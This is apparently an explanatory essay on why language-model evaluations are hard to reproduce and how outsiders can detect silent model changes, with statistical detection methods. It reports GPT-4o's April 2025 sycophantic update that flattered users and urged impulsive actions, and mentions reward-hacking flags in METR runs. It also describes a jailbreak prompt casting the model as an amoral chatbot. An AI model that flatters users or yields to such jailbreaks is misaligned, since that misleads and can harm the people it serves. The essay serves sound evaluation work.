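Researchers who use hosted models as tools ran into this problem before METR did. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of its Codex models that access would end on 23 March, which left too little time to repeat even one substantial experiment.

In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that about a hundred papers had used Codex, and argued that independent researchers would no longer be able to check or build on the published results. After such complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could keep using Codex through its research access programme. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that researchers had to apply and that OpenAI decided whom to approve, without making clear who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take.

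The protest extended access for some researchers, but it didn't keep the models available to everyone who might later want to check a paper. One such paper, by Ahmed and colleagues, tested ways of prompting a model to summarise computer code, mostly on the Codex model code-davinci-002. When another group tried to repeat the work, it could not run any of the Codex experiments, including those on how much each element of the method contributed.

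### How much of the failure is due to retirement?

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Florian Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun studies from two 2024 conferences. They searched 425 articles from the first conference and found 78 that experimented with language models. They added seven from the second, choosing only papers that had earned an official badge for sharing their materials. Of these 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed at first to come with complete code and data, but only five of those ran.

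The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until it had spent about $500. It counted an original result as reproducible if the result fell within the range covering 95% of the rerun values.

| Original paper | Model used in the rerun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: translating code between languages | gpt-4-0613; the paper named no snapshot | Neither of two results in range |
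| Ahmed and colleagues: summarising code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125; the main model had gone | No result in range |
| Siddiq and colleagues: writing search patterns | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 in place of an earlier version; another model had gone | 5 of 26 results in range |
| Zhou and colleagues: finding security flaws | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125; the paper named no snapshot | About two-thirds in range |
| Xiao and colleagues: reading system logs | No model problem reported | 25 of 32 results in range |

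Some differences were large enough to change a paper's conclusion. Ahmed and colleagues had reported that their method summarized code better than a simpler method in three programming languages. In the reruns, it was still slightly better for Java but worse for Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the newer version of the model needs different prompts.

The largest gap involved GPT-4, a model not known to be retired. Pan and colleagues had reported that it translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but the reruns gave 46% to 55%. Their paper didn't name a snapshot, so readers can't tell from it whether the two groups used the same version. OpenAI scheduled gpt-4-0613 for shutdown on 23 October 2026, which makes it hard for the second group to settle the question and for others to check the reruns.

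Retirement explains only a small part of the overall failure to reproduce results. Fifty of the 85 papers could not be reproduced because their authors had shared too little code or data, or none. Among the 18 that looked promising, the team listed retired models as a cause in five, missing files in six and unspecified versions of supporting software in six.

Two of the five papers with retired models are in the table above because part of their work still ran. Retirement could therefore have contributed to only three of the 13 complete failures. Two of those three papers also had faulty code. In the third, the listed problems were a retired model and an outside service that had also closed, so more careful work by its authors wouldn't have prevented the failure.

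Angermeir and colleagues deliberately didn't ask the original authors for help, so some of the missing files may still exist, and the study may overstate how much of that damage is permanent. But the papers were only about a year old at the time, and many more of their models have been retired since. Repeating the study on the same 18 papers today would probably find more retired models and at least as many missing files.

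The badges were little help. Sixteen papers had a badge for materials that reviewers had judged reusable, but a year later half of those papers no longer met the badge's requirements. A reviewer who runs a paper's code in 2024 can confirm that it works with the models available then, but not that OpenAI will keep serving them.

### When the retired model is the grader

Many tests use one model to grade another's answers, so a provider can also disrupt a test series by changing or retiring the grader.

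The clearest case is Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how toxic a text is. Researchers have used it for years to compare how often language models produce abusive text. Jigsaw retrains it from time to time, partly to correct biases, so the same sentence can receive different ratings in different years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to re-rate the output of the models in HELM, a large public comparison run by Stanford University, and the models' ranking changed.

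Researchers often copy the scores of older models from earlier papers and compute only their own model's score, so the comparison can mislead if the grader has changed in between. Suppose the old grader flagged 80 of 1,000 answers from an older model as toxic, and the current grader flags 55 of 1,000 from a new model. The new model appears safer. But if the current grader would flag only 50 of the older model's answers, the new model is slightly worse.

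After a grading model is retired, a tester can still compare an older model with newer ones if someone saved the older model's full answers and not only its scores, because she can have the current grader score those answers. She doesn't need the older model itself, so in this respect retiring a grader does less damage than retiring a model being tested. If a paper published only a percentage, that percentage is tied to a grader that may no longer exist.

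OpenAI retired its text-moderation models outright in October 2025. These models classified text under headings such as hate and violence, and some researchers used them as graders. OpenAI directed customers to a successor, omni-moderation, which has additional headings and calibrates its scores differently, so a score of 0.5 from the new model may not mean what it meant from the old one. Testers who had used both on the same answers before the retirement could work out how the two scales relate, but anyone who starts now has only the old scores that others recorded.

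METR's series is less exposed, because programs check the results of most of its tasks. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and human reviewers then decide whether they do. Reviewers check only the flagged runs, so a change of model could still affect the results if the new one missed runs that the old one would have flagged.

Human graders, such as the METR staff who judged the evaluation designs in the November update, don't depend on a developer keeping a model available, but people leave and standards shift. If reviewers approve a model's designs in 2028, METR will want to know whether they would also have approved the designs from 2026. If it has kept the old designs, it can find out by mixing some of them in with the new ones without telling the reviewers which are which.

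## How a model changes behind an unchanged name

A tester who requests the same model name in January and December may get answers from two different systems. The weights, the serving stack around them, or the product she uses to reach the model may have changed. Abraham and Bucknall divide changes in much the same way, into model, system and surface layers. Testers can guard against some of these changes by pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias.

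| What changes | Typical causes | What a tester might see | Does pinning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider points an alias to a new model, or trains the old one further | Different skills, style and refusals, often all at once | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise to leave the snapshot alone |
| Serving stack | A new system prompt, a stricter filter, different routing, a faulty server | More refusals, garbled answers, or lower scores on some requests | No |
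| Product surface | The chat application gets a different model, prompt or tools from the API | Scores move in the application but not through the API | Only for tests through the API |

The software that serves a model also differs between hosts. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not. In a chat application, testers usually cannot select a fixed version of the model. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven providers that run both an application and an API, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the application was using.

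Changes also differ in whether the provider intended them and told anyone. Testers can split their results at the date of an announced change, but they have to work out the date and cause of an undisclosed one from the model's answers. If the change is a fault, the provider may not know about it either. Once the provider fixes it, results from before the fault may still be comparable with those from after the fix, but not with those collected in between.

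### A name that DeepSeek kept re-pointing

DeepSeek introduced the name deepseek-chat in May 2024 and repeatedly replaced the model behind it. Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases under the name over nineteen months. When DeepSeek switched the name to its V2.5 model, it explained in its change log that it was keeping the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder so that existing programs would continue to work.

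This is convenient for a company that wants to improve its chatbot without rewriting code. But if a tester had measured deepseek-chat every six months, DeepSeek would have put out about three releases between measurements. She could have matched each score to its release using DeepSeek's published dates, but she couldn't have told which release caused a change or used the same name to go back and test the releases she had skipped.

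### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

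A tester who asked ChatGPT's "GPT-4o" the same questions every day that week could have measured three systems: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt. By Wednesday she would have been testing the old model again. If she had tested only on the Wednesdays before and after the update, she would have seen no change.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name.

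OpenAI's account of 2 May gave specific dates for the change, so in the end the update wasn't silent. But OpenAI wrote it because the update had gone visibly wrong. Its tests before release had mostly looked good, and users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI might never publish such a detailed account of a change that users don't notice or don't mind, such as a modest gain in hacking ability.

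### Grok 4 on the web and through the API

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, documented a change that the developer did not explain. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a statement that drew unsupported ethnonationalist conclusions from accepted ideas in evolutionary biology. They sent the statement to each model through the API and by hand through the public website.

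Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, Grok 4's scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92. Between 8 and 11 November, they all fell between 70 and 75. The average score through the API was 24.8 in both periods. A tester using only the API would have seen no change, while website users were now getting consistently high ratings for pseudo-science.

The two routes also gave different scores for other models, and neither was consistently higher:

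| Model | Period | API average | Web average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27 October to 3 November 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| Grok 4 | 8–11 November 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8–11 November 2025 | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 23–24 November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14–15 February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14–15 February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |

The February average of 5.5 for Grok 4.1 Fast is misleading by itself. Thirteen of the 15 web answers were 0, and the other two were 40 and 42. In one answer the model gave 40 and then added a 0, which looks more like a malfunction than a low opinion of the statement.

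Scarso and colleagues call the November change a silent patch. They note that on 7 November Elon Musk, who runs xAI, reposted a claim that the company had updated Grok's system prompts, though they found no official documentation. Their first two rounds were exploratory and used fewer runs than the later ones, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large shift in both the average and the spread.

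It is less certain what caused the change. Either a new system prompt or routing the website to a different model would explain it. Later in November, Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 in all 20 runs through the API, close to what the website had started to return under the name Grok 4. The newsletter essay *Version Drift* advises testers to report the change they observed and not to invent a cause, which applies here because either explanation could be right.

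Scarso and colleagues also used two control statements, one expressing mainstream evolutionary biology and the other a discarded theory of inheritance. In every round and on both routes, each model's average rating was between 95 and 100 for the first and between 0 and 5 for the second. If they had tracked Grok with these statements alone, they would have missed the change.

### Faults in the serving stack

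In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, and InfoQ (2025) summarised the details:

- A routing error affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
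- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, interfered with how the system selected tokens for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Pinning a snapshot did not protect testers, because the faults lay outside the model's weights. The faults were also hard to recognise because Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. As a result, users' reports did not suggest a single cause.

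A fault that affects a minority of requests can still distort a test. Suppose a model normally answers 71 of 100 questions correctly, and a fault halves its chance of success on 16% of requests. The expected score is then 0.84 × 71 + 0.16 × 35.5, or about 65. A tester who ran her questions during that hour would probably have recorded a drop of about six points, even though the model snapshot had not changed.

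In a passage quoted on Willison's blog (*Anthropic*), Anthropic stated that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but they can use the published dates of the faults to find results that may have been affected and repeat those runs, though only while the model is still in service. A tester whose only run of Claude Opus 4 took place on 26 August 2025 can no longer replace it through Anthropic's service, because Anthropic retired the model in June 2026.

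In spring 2026, a different set of problems affected Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude, and users complained for six weeks. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes caused the problems and also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the changes at different times in March and April and each affected a different part of the traffic. Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April.

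The changes did not affect the weights or the API, so they did not affect testers who called the API from their own scaffolds. But a tester who used Claude Code as her scaffold could have recorded lower scores for the same model, and she would have had a chance of finding the reason only if she had noted the Claude Code version as well as the model name.

Someone outside the company can't easily tell whether a changed result comes from new weights, a new safety policy, a serving change or ordinary randomness, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li acknowledge in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). In their tests, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote through the web interface passed every test one day but failed one the next day. They suggest that the infrastructure may have changed silently. However, they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail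 in another, so randomness could also explain the failure.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), the best-known study of changes in a model's behaviour, set off an argument about how to interpret such changes. In it, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

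OpenAI offered the two versions of GPT-4 in the study as separate snapshots, so testers who pinned the March snapshot could have kept using it. The change would have surprised only people who used GPT-4 under a name that OpenAI could switch to another snapshot. Chishti and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to cite the study as evidence of drift without any change of version.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who had earlier criticised the withdrawal of Codex, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They also pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite", without doing any mathematics.

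Narayanan and Kapoor tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at telling primes from composites and that only their default guess had changed.

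The current version of the study uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The reason is easier to see with two quantities. Let a be the share of primes that the model calls prime, and b the share of composites that it wrongly calls prime. A test containing only primes measures a. On a test with equal numbers of both,

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

A model that ignores the number and guesses has the same a and b, so it scores 50% whatever its favourite answer. If GPT-4's results on primes were the same as in the first version of the study, the formula gives the missing value of b:

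| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes called prime (a) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy on the balanced test | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Composites called prime (b), calculated | 29.6% | 0.2% |
| Difference between a and b | 68.0 points | 2.2 points |

On these figures, the March version could tell many composites from primes, while the June version could barely do so. So "equally bad" seems too strong. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. More than nine in ten composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor, so this removed most of the easy cases.

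The balanced test shows a real drop in performance, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost the ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had told the models to think step by step, and the June version often ignored this and answered only yes or no. They measured the effect of that instruction in another test, which asked the models to count the "happy numbers" in a range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) Without the instruction, GPT-4's accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% in March to 32.0% in June. With it, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it gained much less from being told to reason first.

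The programming test most clearly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%, so GPT-4 had become better at these problems.

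A change in formatting can also look like a gain in ability. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran GPT-4 in a scaffold that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version found the correct answer but didn't give it in the format the scaffold required, so the scaffold returned an error. If this had been a test of hacking, a tester might have reported a dangerous new ability, even though some of the improvement came from better formatting.

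### When a refusal looks like a lost skill

A test of dangerous capabilities can have the same weakness as the test that used only prime numbers. If every task asks for something harmful, a model that refuses such requests by default scores zero no matter how capable it is.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the models 100 sensitive questions, first plainly and then with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. The jailbreak told the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. The table shows how many questions each version answered directly.

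| Model | Plain question | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

Someone who sent GPT-3.5 only the plain questions in March might have concluded that it could answer almost none of them, but with the jailbreak it answered all of them. GPT-4's results are harder to interpret. It answered fewer questions in June even with the jailbreak, probably because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou suggest. But the answer rate can't show whether the June version could still have produced the other 69 answers.

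Suppose that in January a model attempts 95 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 57, or 60% of those it attempts. By December, the provider has added a filter, and the system refuses 40 of the tasks. If it still solves 60% of the rest, its score falls from 57 to 36. A reader who sees only the two scores would think the model had lost more than a third of its ability.

A filter protects against people who can't get around it, but anyone who bypasses it or obtains the weights can still use the skill. A model that has really lost the skill is less dangerous in both cases.

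Testers can reduce the confusion by counting refusals separately from failed attempts. The success rate on attempted tasks is then informative but not always reliable, because a filter that mainly blocks the hardest tasks will raise that rate and make the model seem to have improved. Testers can also add harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as finding and repairing a flaw in an ordinary program. These serve the same purpose as the composites in the prime-number test. If the model does as well as before on the harmless tasks but much worse on the harmful ones, refusal is a more likely explanation than lost ability.

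Refusals can also depend on how the model is accessed. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate Scarso and colleagues' pseudo-scientific statement in all 15 runs on the web, but rated it 25 every time through the API. Testing a model one way can therefore be misleading about how it behaves when accessed another way.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview and reported that the newer one was more capable. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor had reasonably expected a model's capabilities to stay largely the same under one name, because models acquired them in an expensive first stage of training that developers never repeated.

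AISI uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to fully control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. It had not completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower".

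Anthropic then gave AISI access to a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what leading models can do.

The change from 3 to 6 completed runs could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both versions were equally good. The 9 successes could have fallen among the 20 runs in 167,960 ways. In 62,120 of these, the split is at least as uneven as 3 to 6, in either direction, so the probability is about 0.37.

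AISI would have needed many more runs to settle the question with this measure alone. A tester needs roughly 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so 80 runs could use as many as 8 billion.

Other results make it more likely that the newer version really improved. If the earlier version also had ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", it completed 3 of 20 runs across the two simulations, while the newer version completed 9 of 20. The probability of a gap that large by chance is about 0.08. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests and also found the newer version much stronger.

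Epoch AI calls the two versions "early" and "April". Anthropic gave the April version to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. AISI published its first results in April, but they came from the early version.

The shared name confused a public debate about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people argued that the two were about equal, and GPT-5.5 did complete 3 of 10 runs on "The Last Ones", as many as the early version. According to Epoch AI, these people weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the published scores came from the early version. But they were comparing GPT-5.5 with a model that Glasswing members weren't using. AISI had named only "Claude Mythos Preview" in its April report, and clarified in its May report that the two sets of results came from different checkpoints.

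## How outsiders can detect an unannounced change

AISI knew it was testing a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had provided it. Testers who get no such information have to rely on the model's outputs. They can collect answers at two times, such as January and December, and use a hypothesis test to assess whether the same system could have produced both sets.

Let P stand for the probabilities with which the January system gives each possible answer to a prompt, and Q for the same probabilities in December. The two hypotheses are then

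H₀ (no change): P = Q for every prompt

H₁ (change): P ≠ Q for at least one prompt

The tester sees only samples from P and Q, so she can make two kinds of mistake. Chance may make the two sets of answers look different when the system has not changed, causing a false alarm, or make them look so alike that she misses a real change. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change when there is one.

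Most tests produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. Raising the alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% is reasonable for a single comparison. But someone who checks a model every hour makes 8,760 comparisons a year, and at that threshold she would get about 438 false alarms from a model that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes continuous monitoring as the choice of an alarm time:

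τ = the first time t at which Wₜ > b

Here Wₜ measures the evidence of change up to time t, and b is a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms, but the tester takes longer to notice a real change. If each check costs $1, she spends $2 a year checking twice a year, but $8,760 a year checking every hour.

### The cost of repeating the capability test

The obvious way to look for a change in a capability is to test the capability again. Suppose a model succeeded in half of its attempts at a set of hacking tasks in January, and the tester wants to know whether it now succeeds in 60%. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of attempts she needs at each date is

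n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, n is about 385, so she needs about 770 attempts in total. If she made fewer than about 196 attempts in January, no number of later attempts would give her 80% power.

If each attempt uses a million tokens at $3 per million, the 770 attempts cost about $2,300. Long tasks such as AISI's network simulations can cost far more. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper checks that detect any change in a model's outputs, even when its success rate stays the same.

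### Comparing complete answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of sampled answers. Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text, and an average of ten answers per prompt from each system. They cut the answers off at 50 tokens. For two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. If k is that count, x and x′ are January answers and y and y′ are December answers, the distance between the two systems is

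MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all such pairs. (MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Gao and colleagues also rescale k, which doesn't affect the idea.)

Suppose two January answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two December answers, but a January answer and a December answer match at only nine. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the system had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

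To find out whether a distance of 6 is more than chance would produce, the tester mixes the January and December answers, splits them at random into two equal groups and calculates the distance again. She repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If only four of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and she concludes that the system has changed.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered by quantizing them (storing the weights in a less precise number format to save money) or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4%, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit models from full-precision ones. They also compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and 11 of the endpoints gave significantly different answers. Each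 audit cost less than $1.

That test compared hosts with published weights, not one date with another, but Gao and colleagues point out that earlier answers from the same endpoint can also serve as the reference. A tester who has saved enough answers can therefore use the method on closed models too.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, rather than a long answer, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Each reply then contains five to 20 precise numbers, depending on the provider, which give far more information than the token alone.

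The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the tester can't just check whether they are identical. She sends "x" ten times at each date and averages the log probability of each token. If a token is missing from one reply's list, she fills in the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the average gap between the two dates:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in January and December. If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.8 and −3.0 in January and −0.6, −1.5 and −3.2 in December, S is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.2. She gets a p-value by shuffling the replies, as in model equality testing.

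To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them on between one and 512 conversations, removing a fraction of their weights, or adding random noise. The two rival methods were model equality testing and comparing accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

They scored the methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

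| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two overlap, so the difference in accuracy between them is uncertain, but they clearly differ in price. A complete comparison by log-probability tracking takes 20 requests and costs about $0.0003 at the prices used in the table, compared with about $2,300 for the hacking test above. DailyBench, an attempt at regular monitoring that ran standard tests on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

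Model equality testing did worse here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, probably because many of the changes were very small. Log-probability tracking often detected a single step of fine-tuning. None of the methods was good at detecting short runs of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the model much less.

### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers.

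Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24, and they counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule kept false alarms down, but it must have missed many changes of a size the method could detect in the laboratory. Comparing each day with the previous one also makes slow drift hard to see, so a tester studying the whole year should keep the January replies as a fixed reference.

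The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed them. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. That sounds as if open models were much less stable than closed ones, but the method can only monitor endpoints that report log probabilities, and most of those in the study served open models. The published totals are by provider. Grouping OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure as the providers of closed models reproduces the split between 34 and three, so it is probably right:

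| Providers | Endpoints | Years of monitoring, added up | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hosts of open models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.08 |
| OpenAI, xAI and Azure | 37 | 11.3 | 3 | 0.27 |

Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes and 74% of the monitoring time. If both groups had changed equally often, about 27 of the changes would have affected open models, so the selection of endpoints explains most of the 34, but not all. Per year of monitoring, open models changed about four times as often as closed models. That ratio is very rough, because the closed group had only three changes and two of the 37 appeared on both a free and a paid endpoint for the same model.

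OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no detected changes, which is consistent with its promise to keep snapshots fixed. But their combined monitoring time was only 6.9 years, so a true rate of 0.4 changes per endpoint per year could still have produced none.

The study by Chauvin and colleagues can't show whether closed models in general are more stable, because the models it left out are not a random selection. Its method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Anthropic did not offer log probabilities in March 2025, according to a survey of providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), so the method could not have monitored Claude.

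### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. A very small change to the model can break the tie and visibly change the output.

The reason lies in how temperature affects the choice of token. If g is the gap between the model's scores for its two leading tokens and T is the temperature, it picks the first with probability

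p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the scores are tied, p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update moves the gap from 0 to 0.01. At temperature 1, p rises only to 50.2%, and a tester would need a very large number of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, p rises to 99.995%, so a few samples are enough. For an ordinary prompt with a clear favourite, a low temperature makes the update harder to detect, because the model gives the favourite both before and after it.

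Exact ties should almost never occur in theory. In practice, limited numerical precision and the variation caused by other customers' traffic produce plenty of prompts that behave like ties even at temperature 0. The tester finds them by trial and error:

1. She sends a large number of very short random prompts, three times each, at temperature 0.
2. She keeps five prompts that returned more than one first token.
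3. She sends each of the five another 50 times and stores the results as her baseline.
4. At every later check, she sends each prompt three times and compares the results with the baseline.

Three tries per candidate will reveal an even tie 75% of the time. Missing some doesn't matter, since she can simply try more prompts.

The simplest rule for step 4 is to raise the alarm if a token appears in the baseline but not in the new sample, or the reverse. With one prompt, this would cause far too many false alarms, because an unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens will give the same token in all three new samples a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues instead measure how far the share of each token has moved and average the result over the five prompts. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that all five prompts give three identical tokens is (1/4)⁵, or about one in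 1,000, assuming even and independent ties. If an update has broken all the ties, every prompt will give three identical tokens.

On altered versions of nine small open models, this method reached an AUC of about 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes is recorded in the public changelog of Together AI, a model host, which redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters on 29 January 2026. This is evidence that the method detects real substitutions, although such a large change is easy to detect.

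The researchers left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens, which excluded most of the strongest models. The method has trouble with models that reason before answering if the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token the model produced. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock failed for this reason. The method also relies on a temperature at or near 0, which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and the successors to Opus 4.7 don't accept.

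### Text-only checks for recent closed models

Testers of those models have to rely on ordinary text output. In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues proposed a cheap way to use this output in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. When picking "at random", a model consistently chooses some options much more often than others, and this pattern differs from model to model.

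The baseline consists of 1,000 answers to each of five such questions. A later check takes 50 answers to each. For every question, a chi-squared test compares how often each option appeared:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected counts are those both samples would show if they came from the same system. Miao and colleagues then combine the five p-values in a way that gives heavy weight to one very unusual result, even if the other four questions are uninformative.

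One experiment tested a detection method on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, by substituting each model for every other. For the four models in the cost analysis, the method made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and a check of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But replacing one named model with another is a much larger change than a minor update, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect minor updates.

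### Where these tests fail

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat several detection methods, mainly as a dishonest host might. Some of the weaknesses they found matter just as much when the provider is honest.

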